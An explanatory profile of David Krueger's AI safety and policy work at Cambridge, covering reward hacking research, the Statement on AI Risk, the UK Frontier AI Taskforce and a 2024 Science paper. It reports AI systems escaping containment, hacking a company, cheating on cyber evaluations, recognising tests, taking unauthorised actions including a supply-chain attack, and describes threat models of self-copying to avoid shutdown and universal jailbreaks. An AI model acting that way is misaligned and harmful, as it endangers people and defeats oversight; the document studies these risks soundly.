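# David Krueger's AI policy work during his Cambridge years, 2021 to 2024

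## Who is David Krueger, and how did he come to work on AI policy?

David Krueger is an American machine learning researcher who works on reducing the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI). From 2021 to 2024 he was an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, where he led a research group on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. He also worked on policy during those years. He came up with the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, joined the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce a few months later, and co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* on extreme risks from AI. He now teaches at the University of Montreal and runs Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to end the race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive work.

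### From Montreal to Cambridge

Krueger earned his first degree in mathematics at Reed College, according to *David Krueger*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that now partly funds his post. He had been interested in AI as a philosophical question since high school. He told the journalist Henri Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* (2026) that he also came across people online, mostly outside the field, who argued that a superintelligent system might take over the world and kill everyone. He found the argument compelling but thought AI was centuries away.

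That changed in 2012, when he watched online lectures by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies today's AI. Krueger later told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that after the lectures, superintelligence seemed possible within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, and did his graduate work with him, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville at the University of Montreal and its AI institute, Mila.

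He also went because he wanted to hear experts explain why he should not worry. By his account, nobody had an answer because nobody was thinking about the question. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI, Expert Urges Governments*, he recalled in August 2026 that raising it "would get you laughed out of the room" and that it took him a couple of years to find anyone who shared his concern. In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for New Scientist, Krueger (2023) attributed the silence to history and culture. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, he argued, so by 2012 most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving and had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They assumed that outsiders who asked were ignorant. Krueger was on the losing side of those conversations for years, and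 he says little about the sceptics' own reasons.

At Cambridge he joined the engineering department's Computational and Biological Learning Lab and became an affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose biography of him lists "education, outreach, governance, and advocacy" alongside his technical research. His group was called the Krueger AI Safety Lab, and the ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* lists one of its affiliates under that name. Around January 2023 he had seven doctoral students. He had no research agenda of his own for them to carry out and tried to let them direct their own work, according to the introduction to an interview, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*.

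### Why an AI system might escape control

Deep-learning systems learn their behaviour through training rather than following rules that developers write line by line. In reinforcement learning, a program called an "agent" tries different actions and receives numerical rewards, and training shifts it towards the actions that earned more. At Cambridge, Krueger co-wrote two papers on how behaviour learned this way can differ from what the designers wanted.

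In the first, the reward is correct and the agent still learns the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent kept its skills but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as going to the coin. The same thing happened in a maze, where an agent headed for the top right corner after the researchers had moved the cheese elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the coin result. There are remedies for this particular case. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels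 greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that went back for the coin after further learning in the altered levels, with no reward information there. But to add the right kind of variety, a developer has to guess which features the agent might confuse, which is easy with coins and much harder with an AI system that does open-ended work.

The other paper concerns flaws in the reward itself. Designers can rarely specify everything they want, so they reward a stand-in, or proxy. One program in a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting "powerups" and never followed the track. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of this failure. J is the total reward that a way of behaving (a "policy") earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which J_proxy(π)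 < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′), so that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. For example, a cleaning robot's owner might value the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but reward the robot only for the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), although the owner would get twice as much from the second. If the owner rewards the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal can occur.

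Safe proxies of that kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that once every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. Their definition is strict because a proxy counts as hackable if any harmful step exists, even one that training might never take, and they concede that this weakens the practical conclusion. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from later work, under which a reasonable proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than some reference policy.

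These failures are harmless in a video game, but the worry is that a far more capable system could fail in the same way. An incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas one that competently pursues a wrong goal can make things arbitrarily bad. Langosco and colleagues note that such a system may seek power, deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down, since each of these helps with almost any goal. Krueger argued in New Scientist that human intelligence let our species outcompete others for resources, that many of them went extinct, and that AI could do the same to us. In response to the objection that people will control the AI, he thought many might accept a 1 per cent risk of their system breaking loose and killing everyone in exchange for a 99 per cent chance of enormous wealth and power. He also told the Canadian committee that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous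 but not that it is safe.

The experiments support the claim that training can produce goals nobody intended, but the step from there to extinction rests on argument. Mattila, a sceptic, told his readers that nobody had yet shown him how a doomsday would come about. When he asked Krueger how it would happen, Krueger began with "We do not actually know", then described a world in which AI runs the factories, the weapons and the supply of everything people need to live. By August 2026 Krueger could point to more than game-playing agents. An OpenAI system had broken out of its enclosure during safety testing and hacked into another AI company. Krueger told Democracy Now! that researchers should expect this, given how little they understand these systems. The incident is good evidence of weak containment, but it doesn't establish how large the eventual danger is.

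### The turn to governance

During his Cambridge years, Krueger called advanced AI "an unprecedented global coordination challenge" in *David Krueger*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. He wrote that technical research "may play an important role, but is unlikely to play a decisive ...".

The reason is partly economic. Krueger (2023) told an audience of researchers that December, in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, that safety is expensive; keeping a human in the loop, for instance, gets harder and costlier. Safety is also a common good. When a developer spends money to lower the risk of extinction, everybody benefits but only the developer pays, so each developer spends too little. A perfect fix for the coin problem would not change that incentive. He went further with Mattila, saying that the source of many of these problems is more likely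 social than technical, and that companies may build systems that ruthlessly pursue profit because such systems win in the market, without any programming error.

Krueger was thinking about collective action and how to organise society better before he became interested in deep learning, so his policy work partly continued an older interest. His Future of Life Institute profile lists mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to good joint outcomes, among his interests. He returned to the theme in November 2023, in the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023). He argued that humanity struggles to make collective decisions that serve the common good, from climate change to nuclear war, and that without better global governance it will fail to cope with AI too. His early ideas about what to do were more modest. In the profile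 he offered a few "quick thoughts", chiefly that somebody must define which categories of system need which kind of oversight, and that AI experts should help.

### The Statement on AI Risk

By the spring of 2023, many more people were paying attention to this. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and its more powerful model GPT-4 in March. That month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few came from the leading AI companies.

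On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists textbook authors, professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. It notes that Meta's leaders were absent. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed.

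The organisers left out remedies on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that they had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would dilute the message. People who disagreed about which risk was most likely, or about what to do, could all sign a single sentence. The center also wanted to address a taboo that Krueger had been complaining about for a decade. It wrote above the text of its *Statement on AI Risk* that experts found the most severe risks hard to talk about, and that a public list of signatories would let each of them see how many others took those risks seriously.

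It seems safe to say that the idea and format of the statement were Krueger's, and that the center organised the campaign. He told the Canadian committee that he "initiated" the statement. On the day of its release, Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press described him as an academic "who helped push for the letter". The center's FAQ page credits him with the idea of a one-sentence statement, meant to draw a broader consensus than a longer letter would, and the center had no obvious reason to give him credit he hadn't earned. The press release does not name him, however, and the center's list of signatories identifies him only as an assistant professor at Cambridge.

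### How governments and critics responded

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". In Washington, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that its risks had to come first if the country was to seize its opportunities. Neither government promised anything specific. Jean-Pierre's tone had changed since a press conference at which she could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone. Krueger had opened his New Scientist piece with that exchange earlier that spring.

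Many critics saw the executives' signatures as publicity. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) argued that the lack of detail was a big draw for people like Altman and Amodei, because the sentence talked up the power of their technology and committed them to nothing. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* similarly complained that the statement didn't say what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it. The brevity did make it unclear what people had agreed to. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, signed and then explained on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had passed over the word "extinction".

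A related charge was that the companies wanted regulation because it would keep out newcomers who could not afford it. A columnist in the Telegraph wrote that incumbents "have a vested interest in barriers to entry", which a reader quoted in the online discussion under *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*. Altman's conduct that month gave the charge some support. He told the US Senate that AI needed regulation and backed government licences for makers of the largest models, yet he also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned rules, before partly retreating. But the charge is a poor explanation of the statement as a whole, because most of the signatories were academics with no market to protect, as others in the same discussion pointed out. One participant answered that professors benefit too, since signing a statement about a distant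 catastrophe is easier for them than changing work that does harm now.

The most substantial objection was that talk of extinction would draw attention from what the AI Now Institute's *The AI apocalypse* calls AI's "real, less sensational dangers", such as bias and misinformation. Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the industry, objected that the alarm came from people who had invested billions of dollars in these same companies. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage multiple risks at once, and said that systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use and cyberattacks were also urgent. He told O'Brien that nobody was saying ChatGPT itself could cause a catastrophe, and that the point was to act before one happened. His reasoning is hard to fault, but it answers the political worry less well, because ministers and newspapers have limited time and the companies had just helped to decide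 which risk got their attention.

Krueger was disappointed with governments, and told Mattila that he had been hoping for "more of a reaction" from them. He went to work for a government later in 2023.

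## What did Krueger do for the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce?

Krueger spent about six months helping to set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British government team that tested the most capable general-purpose AI systems ("frontier AI") for dangerous abilities. He says he was one of its research directors. He left in early 2024, after the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and now thinks that this kind of testing gives false assurances.

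### A research team inside government

The government announced the taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of funding, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. The Statement on AI Risk came out a month later, so it cannot have prompted the taskforce, but it may have contributed to Rishi Sunak's announcement in June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) linked the panic among policymakers at that time to the statement.

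Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the Taskforce's chair the same month. His job was to hire researchers who could themselves test frontier models. A model that writes software well could also help someone attack computer systems, and one that is good at biology could make biological threats worse. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for these abilities, or the companies would be "marking their own homework".

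Hogarth tracked progress by his team's combined years of experience in frontier AI research. When he arrived, the department that housed the Taskforce employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join and had three years' experience. The total was 50 years by 7 September and 150 by 30 October, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report, even though the government could not compete with industry pay. A government department rarely recruits that many specialists in 18 weeks, but the measure is crude, since a few senior hires can raise it a lot and it doesn't show what the team achieved.

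The team had also worked with 11 outside organisations by the end of October. ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, Apollo Research on deceptive behaviour, and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of social effects. The Center for AI Safety, which had run the campaign for Krueger's statement, was to help the Taskforce reach the wider scientific community.

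The Taskforce took longer to get access to the models. Several large companies promised early and deeper access in June 2023. In September the Taskforce wrote that companies including Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had "already committed" to this, but at the end of October it was still working with them to secure that access.

The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The Taskforce had prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth (2024) named two main results in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, and ministers turned the Taskforce into a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release. It examined whether they could help with chemical, biological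 or cyber attacks or act on their own in dangerous ways, how they affected people and society, and how well their safeguards held up.

### Krueger's role

Accounts of Krueger's job differ. The September report named Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as research director. It gave Krueger no title and stated that he "will be working with the Taskforce as it scopes its research programme" before the summit. Computer Weekly took this to mean that his role was consultative. The October report does not mention him. On the day the summit opened, the University of Cambridge published an interview in which he called himself "a research director in the Frontier AI Taskforce", and his later biographies describe him as a research director on the founding team.

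Krueger probably did hold the title. He used it through his own university while he was still in the job, so he is unlikely to have invented it. The official reports also don't reliably state who held which post. Hogarth wrote in February that he had announced Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, as a research director in October, but the October report describes her only as "working with the Taskforce", much as the September report describes Krueger. Krueger's role may also have grown after September, since he stayed for months after the summit he had supposedly come to prepare for.

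Hogarth announced Krueger's departure on 5 February 2024, thanking him for "a brilliant six months" and saying that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy. The same report lists three research directors: Gal, Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. Krueger's absence from the list doesn't contradict his claim, because he was already leaving.

His day-to-day work is much harder to establish. No public source credits him with a particular test, demonstration, hire or policy decision. Gal, by contrast, said in the University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* that he helped the evaluation teams define their research questions and write and refine their testing protocols. Krueger told Cambridge only that "together" they were developing technical infrastructure to support governance, including ways of evaluating AI systems. It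 is fair to say that he helped found the institute, but nobody outside it can tell how much of its early programme was his.

### What he said about evaluations in 2023

In the Cambridge interview, Krueger argued that governments should be involved in evaluating AI systems. He said developers mostly ran their own tests in-house, and used the Taskforce's phrase about marking their own homework. He called technical measures such as evaluation "urgently needed" because AI systems often behave unpredictably. He thought technical tests might suit a fully trained system, but that open-ended tests involving people could probe it better in some situations.

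The second argument was that nobody yet knew how to interpret the results. The science was immature and had no established best practices, and he wanted his work to make researchers and regulators aware of its limits. New ways of prompting a model might bring out dangerous abilities that testers had missed, or get past its safeguards. It might also be impossible to predict how a system would behave after someone fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) or combined it with other tools.

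If a tester asks a model to help with a cyberattack and gets a useless answer, the tester has learned only that this version of the model failed with this prompt and these tools. An attacker can change all three. A test therefore shows the minimum a system can do, and the system may be capable of much more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same point with a score. If a model correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, it will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attackers don't take their tasks from a test set. Protective measures must cover the abilities testers have found and go some way beyond them.

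The institute's later work supports his view. In February 2026 the institute (AISI) published an automated method for generating "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, and it worked against the best-defended systems. That October it studied AI models of proteins whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. The filtering was effective, but fine-tuning might undo it. AISI also found that standard tests limit how much computing an AI agent can use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. Testing is still useful, but a reassuring result can go out of date without any change to the original model.

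### The dispute over influence

The Taskforce drew criticism before the summit began. On 14 September 2023, Politico published Laurie Clarke's article "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* cited it for concerns about the Alignment Research Centre, the parent of ARC Evals, and described an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit. The Citizens accused the Taskforce of being "riddled with conflicts of interest" and of relying on followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has heavily funded research on extinction risk.

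Some of the ties the critics listed were financial. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Paul Christiano, another board member, had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and co-founded the Alignment Research Centre. Byline Times could not find out whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. These were reasonable questions about a body that would test both companies' models. But the critics' picture of the board was incomplete, because it also included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a practising family doctor.

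The case against Krueger was different. The Citizens called him a prominent effective altruist and listed five grants:

| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $880,000 |
| Open Philanthropy (second grant) | $250,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 |
| EA Foundation Fund | $10,000 |

The grants come to $2.34 million. Byline Times reported that he had "personally received" about $2.3 million, which makes the money sound like income. The Citizens did not say "personally" or explain what the grants were for, and grants of this size to an academic usually pay for students, staff and computing. Both noted that he had helped Mila get a separate $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy. Neither reported that he had a stake in an AI company.

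The charge against Krueger was about his outlook, as The Citizens asked why the government had not chosen researchers with a different view of AI. The money doesn't explain his view, since he was worried about extinction before he entered the field. But it may help explain why people who shared that view had research groups and reputations that made them obvious candidates when the government needed experts quickly.

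The critics also repeated the main objection to the Statement on AI Risk, that concern about a distant apocalypse was crowding out attention to present harms. This was overstated as a criticism of the Taskforce's programme, because societal harm was one of its four demonstration themes. It had brought in Chowdhury to work on that theme, although she left at about the same time as Krueger. The objection is harder to dismiss when applied to politics. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that concern about existential risk often drew attention away from passing new laws and enforcing existing ones against AI companies.

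The government replied in a press release of 18 October that Hogarth and the department were responsible for identifying and addressing any conflicts of interest involving the chair. The government had already promised in the September progress report that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. It did not answer when Byline Times asked what that meant in practice, and it did not respond publicly to the points about Krueger.

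### Why he left, and what became of the testing

In 2026, Krueger told Mattila that he "quit pretty quickly", mainly because he could not continue his public outreach while working for the government and because the institute's work did not seem adequate to the risk. The work was mostly technical research and safety testing, which he thought was immature and would predictably fail. The first reason fits Hogarth's remark about a return to advocacy. The second is hard to check, because Hogarth mentioned no disagreement and Krueger had sounded more hopeful in November 2023, when he called better evaluation methods one way to make AI serve society. He has since become more pessimistic. He later told the Canadian parliamentary committee not to expect any amount of investment to solve safety testing for superintelligent systems in the foreseeable future.

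Mattila also writes in the introduction that Krueger has described many of the institute's methods as "silly" and "BS". Krueger doesn't use either word in the published interview, and Mattila doesn't explain where he said them or which methods he meant, so they add little to the fuller argument he makes there. In the interview, Krueger said that Anthropic could not properly evaluate a model it had recently released, was fairly sure the model knew it was being tested, and went ahead "based on vibes". This is a serious problem for testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. But the company decided to release the model, and a government tester with no power to stop a release could not have changed that.

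Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, saw its record very differently. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he was leaving, Irving (2026) said the institute had done "a tremendous amount to sharpen the conversation around AI risks" in Britain and abroad. In his first few days he had helped with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that companies made in 2024. More recently, the institute's tests of Anthropic's model Mythos had attracted wide attention from governments. He also recalled that when the institute began studying how to contain AI systems that might work against their operators, no developer had defences, so researchers had to simulate them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving was recruiting his replacement when he wrote this, and he said much of the influence he described happened behind the scenes, where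 outsiders cannot judge it.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AISI, and Krueger disagree less about the science than about the value of doing technical safety work despite its limits. Irving thinks that technical safety is progressing too slowly and that no single approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is very likely to succeed. He also discussed why current safety techniques may not be reliable enough in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. In 2025, AISI staff found that many tests for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, as Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported.

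An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, makes a harsher version of Krueger's complaint. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations* argues that evaluations matter only if a bad result can stop a model, and that, as far as the author knew, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to delay or restrict one. The companies also decide who gets access, which gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with them. Testing models one at a time also leaves the public to prove danger, when the companies should have to prove safety. The article quotes AISI's policy that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'"

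Readers answered that some laws now exist, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Others argued that legislators find it easier to require testing once competent testers are available. The second reply is the best defence of what the Taskforce built, but it depends on legislators then requiring the tests. Other governments have at least copied the model. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven more such institutes and describes the British one as the only one with good resources. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules somewhat similar to Britain's approach.

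The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, still tests frontier models, but the work has become harder. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. It later disclosed that during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Krueger's prediction that the testing would break down now looks fairly accurate, although the incident also gave governments direct evidence of how such a model can behave. In October AISI described the security changes it had made to its testing and the work that remained.

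## What did the 2024 Science paper ask governments and companies to do?

Krueger and 24 other researchers published the policy paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science* on 20 May 2024. They asked governments to oversee frontier AI by law, under rules that tighten as systems become more capable, and they asked companies to spend far more on safety. By late 2026 the European Union and two American states had passed laws that make developers report on their most powerful models, though none of these laws requires a licence to build one. Anthropic and OpenAI had also let outside evaluators into their offices by then.

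### A consensus text

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) was the first version of the paper. It came out on 24 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, and had 24 authors. Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher, joined for the *Science* version, which moved Krueger from 18th to 19th in the list. Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, both at Oxford, were the corresponding authors. Krueger was working with the Taskforce when the first version appeared, but the author list gives only his Cambridge post.

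Every co-author had to accept the whole text, so nobody can credit Krueger with any single proposal. In one passage, the paper warns about two problems he studied in his two Cambridge papers on reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation: reward signals usually fail to capture what designers want, and training never covers every situation a system will meet.

The word "consensus" also overstates how much experts agreed. An interim scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley came out in the same week as the *Science* paper. The Jersey Evening Post's *World leaders need to ‘get serious’ about AI* noted that the experts behind it disagreed about how likely extreme risks, such as losing control of AI, were.

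### The argument

Bengio and colleagues began by describing how fast AI was improving. In 2019 OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later similar systems could write software. Companies could also afford to spend much more on AI. Google's parent, Alphabet, held about $114 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2022, while Altman had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. AI had also begun to speed up AI research by automating some programming and chip design. They argued that governments therefore had to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical areas within that decade or the next.

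The main worry was autonomous systems, which can plan, act in the world and pursue goals. GPT-4 was not built to act alone, but developers had quickly connected it to web browsers and chemistry tools. A much more capable system with a goal nobody intended might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across the world's servers to avoid shutdown. People could also give up control gradually, without the system trying to take it. If one company drops expensive human checks on its AI's decisions, its competitors may have to do the same or lose business.

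Safety research and government were both far behind AI development. The University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. It also compared the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million annual budget with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. That comparison is a little unfair because the FDA oversees several industries, but $10 million was also less than a tenth of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-4.

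### The proposals

The best-known request was about money. Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The research they had in mind included:

- supervising systems that can exploit weaknesses in their supervision
- making systems behave predictably in new situations
- understanding how models work inside
- reducing bias
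- detecting dangerous abilities earlier

The one-third target allows up to two dollars of other AI work for every dollar spent on safety. Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. The target would be hard to enforce, because a lot of work makes a model both safer and easier to sell, and a company could relabel that work as safety to meet the target.

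The main proposal for regulation was rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. Strict requirements would apply at once if progress is fast and relax if it slows. This is a clever answer to the disagreement among experts, since a politician who doubts that dangerous AI is coming soon can vote for rules that would impose little burden if the doubt proves right. Small and predictable models would be spared most of the requirements under any version of the plan.

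Regulators would first need to know what companies were building, so the paper asked developers to register frontier systems and report incidents, and governments to protect whistleblowers by law and monitor the use of supercomputers. It also called for outside auditors to work at the developer's site from the start of a model's development, with white-box and fine-tuning access, according to *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a forum post that reproduces much of the published text. White-box access lets auditors examine a model's internals, and fine-tuning access lets them, for example, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests so they can find out what it is able to do.

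The developer would then have to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its plans keep the risk within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. A safety case identifies the hazards, describes the protections and makes falsifiable claims. Governments would set the limits, employ experts to check the argument and hold developers liable if their claims were wrong. The 2023 version had already put the onus on companies and asked for them to be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, but the *Science* version added the detailed treatment of safety cases.

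"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, such as ones that could evade human control. Governments should also be ready to limit what these systems may do on their own, halt their development or release until protections are adequate, and require security strong enough to keep out hackers working for a foreign state. The paper asked companies to publish if-then commitments until such laws existed. These are promises to take specific safety measures if a model shows a specific dangerous capability. Outsiders would check the promises, and regulators could turn the best into standards for everyone.

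### How it would work: a hypothetical case

Suppose a government's red line is a model that can take over a well-defended company network without human help. A developer is halfway through training a new model when its staff find that the model can break into two of ten practice networks.

The regulator already knows about the training run because the developer registered it. The developer must now report the result, and if its managers would rather wait, an engineer can go to the regulator without risking their job. The developer's own if-then commitment also takes effect. It might require the developer to stop most employees from using the model and to move the model's files to more secure machines.

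While training is still under way, auditors fine-tune the model to stop it from refusing, give it better hacking tools and let it run for longer. The model now gets into five of the ten networks. In a safety case, the developer concedes that the model can hack but argues that customers won't be able to use the ability, because a monitoring system blocks at least 99% of attempts. The auditors test that claim with attacks the developer has not seen. If the monitor blocks only 90%, the claim is false and the safety case fails.

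The regulator could then allow training to continue under tighter security, permit release only to approved users, or halt the project until the developer has better protections. If the regulator accepts the 99% figure and criminals later show that it was wrong, the developer is liable.

### Why passing a test is not enough

If the auditors in this example had found nothing, the regulator would have learned much less because, as Krueger had argued in 2023, testers can miss abilities that other prompts would bring out. The *Science* paper therefore rejected the idea that powerful systems are "safe unless proven unsafe".

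Suppose, as a made-up example, that a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the tests would detect it 70% of the time and give no false positives. The chance that the model has the ability and passes anyway is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The chance that it lacks the ability and passes is 80%. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is therefore 6/86, or about 7%. That is much lower than 20%, but still far too high if the danger is a pandemic.

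This calls for a safety margin, with protections beginning well before a model appears able to cross the red line, perhaps when it can complete half the steps of an attack. The margin matters even more when rules are automatic, because a rule that depends on a capability does nothing if the tests miss that capability. This dependence on tests seems to me the weakest part of the plan, and safety cases only partly fix it, since they use much of the same evidence.

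### How people responded

Most of the press coverage repeated the warning that governments were moving too slowly, but TIME reported that the 2023 version's recommendations did not "break new ground" and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. The list of names was new, however, and included Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who also ran a robotics company. He had not signed the earlier open letters and told TIME that he preferred this paper's cautiously optimistic tone.

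Mukherjee (2023), in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter*, reported that some companies objected because they expected high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Stuart Russell, a co-author who wrote a standard AI textbook, called the complaint that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies do. He repeated this in the press release seven months later and also called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

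TIME also reported a familiar objection from some AI developers and commentators, who had warned that licences would favour large companies. Russell answered that thousands of cafés open every year despite all the rules they must follow. Bengio made the better argument that only companies building the largest and most capable models would need a licence, so small firms would pay nothing. His argument holds as long as such models are enormously expensive to build. If they become cheap, either small firms will need licences or dangerous models will escape the rules.

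People already worried about AI responded warmly. The forum post that reproduced the text, *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called it one of the best standalone introductions to the risks. Researchers have also cited it in later surveys, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), though citing it doesn't mean they agree with its proposals. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has made the common objection that more urgent harms should come first. Bengio and colleagues had anticipated this in 2023, writing that present and future risks often share causes and solutions. That is true of reporting and audits, but less obviously true of research funding.

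### What the law requires in late 2026

Lawmakers have gone furthest on reporting:

| Law | What developers of the most powerful models must do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Demand access to a model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, respect whistleblower protections | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
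| New York's RAISE Act (2025), in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Seek fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The European law is the closest to what the paper asked for, because the Commission can act against a model as well as punish a company for poor paperwork. The law's 2026 delays mostly don't affect its rules for general-purpose models, which run on a separate timetable. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

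Britain has no equivalent law. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but then delayed the bill, so AISI still relies on companies to cooperate. None of the laws in the table reserves a third of research budgets for safety or gives auditors the access the paper described.

It is hard to say how much the paper contributed to any of this. Its proposals were already popular among experts, so legislators could have found them in many other places.

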